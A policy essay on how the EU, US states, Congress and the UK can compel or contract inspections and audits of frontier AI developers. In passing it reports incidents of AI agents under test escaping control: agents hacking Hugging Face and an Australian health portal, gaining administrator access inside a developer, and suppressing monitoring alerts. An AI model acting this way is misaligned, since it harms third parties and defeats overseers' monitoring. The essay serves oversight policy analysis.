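During METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, the company corrected a doubtful answer about its training only after METR asked for details, which shows why the power to punish false answers is useful. The European Commission could fine a developer for carelessly giving it an incorrect answer. The risk of a fine gives a company more reason to check its answers, but also more reason to let its lawyers shorten them.

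Few authorities have the legal power to test AI models, search offices and question staff under oath. The European Commission can test general-purpose models, but the articles of EU law on those models do not let it search offices or question staff under oath. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel testimony but has no special power to test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models for years but has none of these legal powers.

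### How the EU's procedure works

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The European Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office handles most of the enforcement. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, have the heaviest duties. They must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

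| Step | What triggers it | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs documents or answers to check compliance, or its scientific panel gives good reasons for a request | Ask for more time, with reasons |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answers were insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the panel | Challenge the independence or expertise of an outside expert |
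| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The developer is not complying, or an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | Give its side first, or offer commitments that the Commission can make binding |
| Fine (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, which includes withholding information or access | See the evidence, reply in writing, and ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine |

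The Commission can skip steps. For example, if a developer ignores a request for information, the Commission can fine it without evaluating the model.

A request can cover the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The AI Office may first talk to the developer informally, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. A lawyer can answer for the company, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to request information as the foundation of the system, because the AI Office cannot judge a developer without reliable information about its models.

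In an evaluation, the European Commission or experts it appoints examine the model themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access the Commission can order, which must suit the purpose of the evaluation. This includes the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Altman promised outside evaluators similar access in September, but the Commission can order it.

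The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could learn exactly how the Commission tests models and train its next model to do well on those tests.

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market without first finishing an investigation, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the evidence appears to show a breach of the Act.

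The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions, but they may not share other companies' secrets with their client.

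### External evaluation in the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and to attack them in search of weaknesses, but does not require them to use outside experts. However, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them.

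The firmer requirement is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluation.

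Under that chapter, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it itself. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or if the developer started looking for evaluators early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must tell the AI Office why it chose its evaluators, or why it used none.

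The Code also covers research after release. Developers must give enough independent researchers free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They may not retaliate against researchers who test responsibly, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Under its agreement with Anthropic, SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish, and neither party has announced a limit on how long Anthropic can delay publication.

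These terms are better than those of the Seoul commitments, which let a company report that no outsiders took part. But the developer still chooses its evaluator, and because only a few dozen organisations in the world are qualified, the Commission would find it hard to disprove a claim that none was available.

### What the Commission has done since August

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about break-ins by their models before the public heard of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At the time, the Commission could not yet enforce the rules.

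On August 29, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, independent external evaluation and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks.

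Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on October 9. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she spoke of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and of others in which Google DeepMind, Meta and organisations that evaluate models had lost control of agents. Several news outlets, starting with Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. But the measures Punto Informatico describes were requests for information, and a month later Virkkunen still spoke of opening an investigation as a possibility.

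On November 6, the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A regulator cannot force a company to hand over information it does not have, although repeated questions may push the company to find out.

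By late November, no evaluation or fine had followed. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reported only requests for information, along with an open letter urging the EU to go further. The letter came from three civil society groups, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

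Less than three months had passed since the first requests, a short time for a new legal process. The Commission may also have received answers that were good enough to make an evaluation unnecessary. But the public cannot judge this, because the answers go to officials who must protect the companies' business secrets.

### Do the rules cover a model that is still in testing?

By October, lawyers were disputing the Act's scope, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some think it applies only to models on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from the real world.

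A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This is a reasonable reading of a law meant to protect people in Europe, though the EU's courts have not yet ruled on it.

Even if the courts agree with the Commission, under the official's reading regulators could not use these powers on an experimental model until it had escaped. METR and Apollo Research have examined unreleased models with the developers' consent, so voluntary inspection currently reaches some of the most dangerous systems earlier than the EU's mandatory inspection can.

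### American and Australian inquiries

The United States has no equivalent of Article 92, so its authorities have mostly used general laws after something went wrong. In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened an inquiry into the leading AI companies under its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reported that the FTC was preparing civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, to make executives provide documents and testify. The FTC had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, and the FTC has to go to court if the company still refuses.

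So far the public knows little about this inquiry beyond its existence, and an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. FTC investigations are largely confidential and can take years. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said there are already plenty of laws to govern AI, and a senior official told the New York Post that the agency was not telling the companies to stop.

The inquiry also covers METR, as Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. METR may have records that help officials check the companies' accounts. But developers may show evaluators less if a regulator can obtain the evaluators' notes. That would be a real loss, since much of what the public knows has come from invited evaluators.

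In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A letter from a senator has no legal force, though a Senate committee can issue a subpoena. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has since testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. METR probably learned much of this through voluntary access, so Congress publicized the information without having to compel the companies to disclose it.

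A parliamentary hearing in Australia concerned a breach linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes it as a portal for health statistics, while California's complaint refers to foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". Neither description shows that an agent read any patient's records.

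The investigators OpenAI invited after the Hugging Face attack could not have examined this breach, because their agreement covered only July 7 to 13. A parliament can decide what to ask and what period to cover. But an Australian committee would struggle to make an executive in California appear, so it too depends partly on the company's cooperation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He sued the company on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large.

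The most important new information comes from Bonta's complaint, which states that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 cases in which agents it was testing escaped its control. Bonta obtained this information through a wider inquiry than that of the Hugging Face investigators. As invited inspectors, they had no right to ask for it, and they could not have found it in the one week of activity they were allowed to study.

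OpenAI supplied the number, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office has also called them "cyber incidents", which sounds worse than losing control of an agent. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

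Bonta claims that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI broke its own policies, and that it put growth ahead of safety. The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. No court has ruled on these allegations. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", but this is not an admission that it broke the law.

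Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about how the company responded to the investigation. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson also says the company has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

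If Bonta's account is right, a state with a subpoena received much less raw evidence than three invited researchers, who had about 1,300 transcripts. This supports the argument that developers show more to people they trust. It does not show that voluntary inspection is enough, because OpenAI chose which week the researchers could examine, and the state, not the researchers, learned about the 80 losses of control.

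Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could still produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must share relevant evidence with the other. A judge could also order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. But if the two sides settle before trial, much of the evidence may never become public. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records on Hugging Face, so they could bring cases later.

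The financial penalties may matter less than such an order. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he named, they would pay $400,000 in total. A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher total. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

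### Staff, time and secrecy

When the AI Office opened in 2024, it planned to have about 100 staff, including 20 from elsewhere in the Commission, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*. The staff had to write guidelines and encourage the use of AI as well as enforce the law. National governments have also been slow. Sixteen EU countries missed an August 2025 deadline to name their AI authorities, and six still had not done so by late 2026, according to 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Those authorities do not supervise general-purpose models, so the delay does not block the Commission's inquiries, but it suggests that regulators can take a long time to be ready to use a legal power.

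The Commission can hire outside experts, but the best candidates may have conflicts of interest. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with developers, though the rule does not automatically exclude them. Applying the rule strictly could leave the Commission with few people who have tested a frontier model from the inside, but applying it loosely would give the public reason to doubt the result. Alternatively, the Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

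Legal procedure also takes time. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. These periods make sense for protecting a company's rights, but a frontier model may be obsolete before they end. In an emergency, the power to keep a model off the market temporarily is therefore likely to matter more than the power to fine.

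Officials may see more than an invited evaluator but publish less. The Commission generally cannot disclose business secrets that it obtains in proceedings against a developer, and its outside experts must also keep them secret. METR, by contrast, can publish its conclusions about Anthropic. Unlike an evaluator with a contract, however, the Commission can overrule a developer that calls something confidential. Under EU rules, it can release the information after giving the developer a chance to object, if it rejects the claim or decides that the public interest in disclosure is greater.

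### The incentive to say less

Once a company expects a lawsuit, a frank answer can become evidence against it. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to look for them.

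A simple calculation shows how large a penalty has to be to overcome this. Suppose a full answer would cost a company *L* in damages. If the company hides the problem, an authority discovers it with probability *q*, and the company then pays both the damages and a fine *F*. Hiding the problem costs *q*(*L* + *F*) on average, so the company does better by answering fully only if

*F* > *L*(1 − *q*)/*q*

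With damages of $300 million and a 20 percent chance of discovery, the fine has to exceed $1.2 billion. If the chance is 50 percent, a fine of just over $300 million is enough. The EU limits fines to 3 percent of turnover, so the Commission could impose the larger fine only on a company with a turnover above $40 billion, and the smaller one on any company with more than about $10 billion.

An authority with skilled inspectors can therefore get honest answers with much smaller fines than one that cannot check what companies tell it. The calculation leaves out damage to a company's reputation, which could make getting caught worse. It also assumes that the company knows about the problem, and a fine for hiding problems may make executives less eager to discover them. A law can counter this by requiring companies to monitor their agents and by treating negligence as an offence, as the AI Act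 does.

### Expertise without legal power

The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that it can test frontier models, through its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, but it has no legal power to make developers submit to testing. The Commission has that power under Article 92 of the EU AI Act but has not yet used it to evaluate a model.

The institute relies on developers' consent. In early 2024, some developers did not let it test new models before release, and it could not compel them to. If a developer refused access today, the institute's experts could still test the public product, but they would lose access to the checkpoints, prototypes and private reasoning that make their work better than a customer's.

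The Commission could fine a developer that refused it access, but it would still need testers with the skill to use that access. The UK could probably give its institute a legal right of access more quickly than the EU could build a team with the institute's experience. Engineers might then be more guarded with inspectors who could report them to a court. American nuclear power offers some reassurance, because utilities kept admitting INPO's inspectors for decades while a federal regulator had the power to shut their plants down. However, INPO and the regulator were separate organisations, and the UK might need to separate its inspectors from its regulator too.

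## Laws that require private audits

A government that lacks skilled inspectors can require developers to hire private ones. Illinois became the first American state to do so on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, and that Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits. Two California laws of September 2026 regulate AI auditors, and a bill in the US House of Representatives would require audits nationwide.

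### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Neither requires an annual outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes both as relying on developers to assess themselves and disclose the results.

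Illinois copied most of its law from the other two states (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws require a developer to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer can comply by reporting that none did, much as it could under the Seoul commitments.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill in 2025. New York's legislators dropped an annual audit requirement from the RAISE Act the same year. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would also have required annual audits.

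### The Illinois audit

The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state Senate required an audit of any company that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The first audits are due from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets these conditions, whichever is later.

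The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have worked with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but does not need a licence. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by contracting with a few specialists.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements. The main requirement is to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The act lets the developer set its own limits, and change them if it publishes a justification within 30 days. These rules would have let Anthropic drop its pledge to pause, as long as it explained why.

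The developer must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor also has to compare the developer's public claims with its internal records. METR did this when it questioned what Anthropic had said about its staff survey, though METR had no legal duty to do so.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or direct tests of a model, so an auditor might have to argue for them. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These limits would seriously hinder an audit after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where the investigators needed AI models to get through the records.

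Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify what it removed. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. The act keeps secret any unredacted copy they receive, but gives them no clear right to demand one. Officials may therefore have to judge a redaction without seeing the removed text.

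A bad audit does not stop a developer from training or selling a model. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a technology reseller, puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says only the attorney general can enforce the law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) says the emergency management agency can too. Both say private citizens cannot sue. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes, so the published report will probably worry it more than the fine.

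### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, but neither law requires developers to be audited. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly excludes such a requirement, and AB 1405 puts duties only on auditors.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers their expertise and independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that misleads it, has a serious conflict of interest or fails to keep information secure.

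From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out audits of AI companies' compliance with state law to join a public register first. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from checking their own work or auditing a company with which they have a relationship likely to impair their judgement. Anyone who worked on the subject of an audit as the company's employee must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but must first give it a chance to object or fix the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

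Auditors must therefore register, while the title under SB 813 is an optional mark of expertise. A developer needs neither kind of auditor unless another law requires an audit, and SB 53 does not require one.

Both bills lost important provisions on their way through the legislature:

- The first version of SB 813 could have protected certified developers in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the enacted version, the fact that a developer had an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case.
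- The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a state commission and had the state publish safety standards, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records. The enacted law has neither.
- An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars this only during the audit, so an auditor could start work for the developer a week later.

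The loss of state safety standards matters most. In Hadfield and Clark's theory of regulatory markets, the government sets a goal and private bodies compete to reach it. California has arranged to recognise the private bodies but has not set the goal.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California had taken only the first step towards audit requirements. The state may require audits later, once it has a supply of auditors. Illinois required audits before it had that supply, and its first audits are due a year before California's register has to open.

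### Two federal bills

In June 2026, members of the House circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It had sections on audits by independent verification organisations and on protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. On July 23, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as part of the same framework as the June draft.

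The FRONTIER Act does not contain the whistleblower section. Its auditors could interview a developer's staff, but the bill itself would not protect engineers from being dismissed for what they said. After the three dismissals at OpenAI, engineers may want that protection before they speak freely.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of inspection. Large developers would have an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed private auditor to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Both duties would apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Illinois.

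| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who inspects | A third party without a licence | A third party without a licence | A body that the Commerce Department licenses |
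| How often | Every year | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Standard | The act's duties, including the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | Whether expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Named access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report |
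| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

### How the FRONTIER Act would license auditors

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would prescribe repairs and keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. A licensed auditor could hire specialists for part of the work but would remain responsible for it. SecureBio, for example, could test a model's biological abilities without inspecting a whole company.

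The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year after the first suitable licence is issued. If no applicant qualified, that duty would never begin. The independence requirement could lead to this, because most organisations with experience of frontier models have worked with developers or depend on them for access.

The auditor would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer would have no formal chance to soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the auditor what it planned to fix, and the auditor would have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. Officials could read the full report on request and review any redaction that seemed too broad.

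If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend a model's training, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. This would give AI auditors the kind of backing that the federal nuclear regulator gives INPO.

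Below that level of danger, the bill does not fine a developer that receives a bad assessment and leaves the weakness unrepaired. Its fines cover failing to hire a licensed auditor, refusing access, missing a report and lying in one. The Under Secretary could write rules requiring some repairs, but an official who disliked regulation could keep those rules weak.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence in any of six circumstances:

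1. The auditor's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The auditor departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
3. A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
4. Models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards.
5. New technology makes its methods obsolete.
6. It breaks its other duties under the bill.

In the fourth case, an auditor could keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, but the developer had ignored the advice. This gives auditors a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

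### The status of H.R. 9925

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee on the day the bill was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action as of September 9. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors would have to reintroduce this one if it has not passed by early January 2027.

The federal bill would displace the Illinois audit requirement if it passed in its present form. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the bill is meant to displace. Illinois had prepared for a milder outcome, in which developers could follow a federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law required audits at least as strict.

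### What companies supported, and on what terms

OpenAI has endorsed the framework that the three state laws share, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The company calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws can add up to a national standard. But the audit requirement is where the Illinois law differs from the other two, so the endorsement is weak evidence of whether OpenAI wanted it. OpenAI also endorsed SB 813 but said it would prefer a national system. In both cases it wanted to avoid following different rules in different states.

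Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, though it said it would prefer a federal law. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has gone further and asked for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties.

A developer gives up little by supporting SB 813, which imposes no duty on it, or SB 53, which requires no audit. Support for the licensed assessments in the FRONTIER Act would be a better test of what the companies want. The bill's general design fits what both companies have asked for, since Lehane called for independent assessments in federal law in his September article. But those requests don't commit either company to the bill's definition of adequate safeguards or its daily fines.

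The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Its representative told a committee that the bill was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's work, Citizen Portal reported. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that the register proposed in the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

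Fathom, an organisation that is not a developer, did the most to promote licensed auditors. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, and Fathom also welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations.

### What can an auditor certify without an agreed standard?

The Chamber's objection applies more strongly to Illinois, where audits are mandatory. An auditor there can establish that a company did what it promised in its framework, but has no official standard for judging whether the promise was a good one.

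The audit gives companies a reason to replace specific promises with vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to review every action of its internal agents and manages 95 percent, while another promises to review "a reasonable sample" and reviews 5 percent. The auditor may have to report a deviation only at the first company, although it is watching its agents far more closely. Companies have to publish and explain any significant change to their promises, so outsiders could at least see them becoming vaguer.

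An audit of compliance is still useful because it can reveal that a company never ran a test it described or that nobody responded to its alarms. Standards can also develop after audits become mandatory. American listed companies had to hire auditors from the 1930s, before the accounting profession had issued formal rules on auditing procedure, and those rules improved after a major fraud in 1938. With AI, however, the failure that leads to better standards might be a catastrophe.

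The FRONTIER Act deals with the problem in two ways. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every developer's framework, which would make it harder for developers to use the vaguest promises. The licensed auditor would also judge whether safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

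If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *D* the damage it would do, a model passes when

*B* > *pD*

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits a year and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The model passes if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 5 percent. The expected yearly damage is $10 billion at a 1 percent chance and $100 billion at 10 percent, so an auditor who cannot tell these probabilities apart cannot determine whether the model passes. Inspectors have sometimes had much cruder evidence than this distinction requires, as METR found with Anthropic's staff survey.

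The test also allows some avoidable danger. At a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, a $10 million safeguard that halved the chance would prevent $5 billion of expected damage each year. The model passes without the safeguard, so the definition does not require it. A very profitable or useful model could carry more risk than a mediocre one and still pass. A better rule would also require any safeguard that prevents more expected harm than it costs. The Under Secretary might be able to add a similar requirement through the minimum requirements for frameworks.

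Under the definition, unlike the Illinois law, auditors must consider whether a model is too dangerous to use. But two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer would have a strong incentive to hire the more optimistic one.

### Shopping for an auditor

None of these measures assigns auditors to developers or pays auditors from a common fund, although those were among the changes that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. The Illinois act lets a developer hire a new auditor each year without explaining why it replaced the last one. Its ban on financial interests prevents some conflicts but may not cover business partnerships. Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic, and a court might have to decide whether that gives either company a financial interest in the other. California's register also covers business relationships, so it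 would be more likely to exclude Accenture.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor, but the government would have more ways to notice. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an auditor's findings, much as engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. Auditors would have to report their sources of income, and Congress would get a yearly study of how independent they were.

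How well these rechecks deter lenient auditing would depend on how often officials ordered them, since catastrophes are too rare to expose a lenient auditor. If only two or three bodies held licences, officials might also hesitate to revoke one because developers could be left without a legal way to comply. Illinois avoids that problem because it does not license auditors, but this also means officials cannot revoke a bad auditor's licence.

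### Who pays if the auditor is wrong?

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A plaintiff could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Nobody could sue an auditor for property damage, however large. An auditor that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

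There is a good argument for limiting auditors' liability. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not pay for the damage from a disaster and might be unable to buy insurance against one. If a single mistaken assessment could bankrupt it, it would probably refuse the work, leaving developers to choose among a few large consulting firms.

But the immunity removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful. The bill forbids auditors from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but the fines in that section apply to developers, so the worst penalty an auditor would usually face is losing its licence. A narrower protection would cap damages at an amount the auditor could insure against, and remove the cap if the auditor was reckless.

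The FRONTIER Act gives the developer no such immunity. California also lets a court hear that a company was audited without treating the audit as proof that the company was careful. Both provisions are close to Amodei's view that complying with AI rules should not shield a developer from liability, and they leave a company with a reason to fix dangers its auditor missed.

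## Oversight of catastrophic risk and regulation by national law

The FRONTIER Act would make federal officials and licensed auditors responsible for overseeing catastrophic risk, while states would keep their laws on privacy, fraud and children's safety. In 2023, OpenAI's co-founders suggested a similar division internationally, with a shared agency working on existential risk and each country deciding matters such as what an AI may say. Congress can impose such a division on the states, but an international agency would need the agreement of every country it inspected.

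### The case for a narrow shared body

A model that helps someone release a pathogen endangers people in every country, and most of them have no vote in the country that supervised the developer. But a chatbot that gives bad tax advice mostly harms its own users, and their government can deal with it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, reasons the same way about the American states. He wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to keep control of deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

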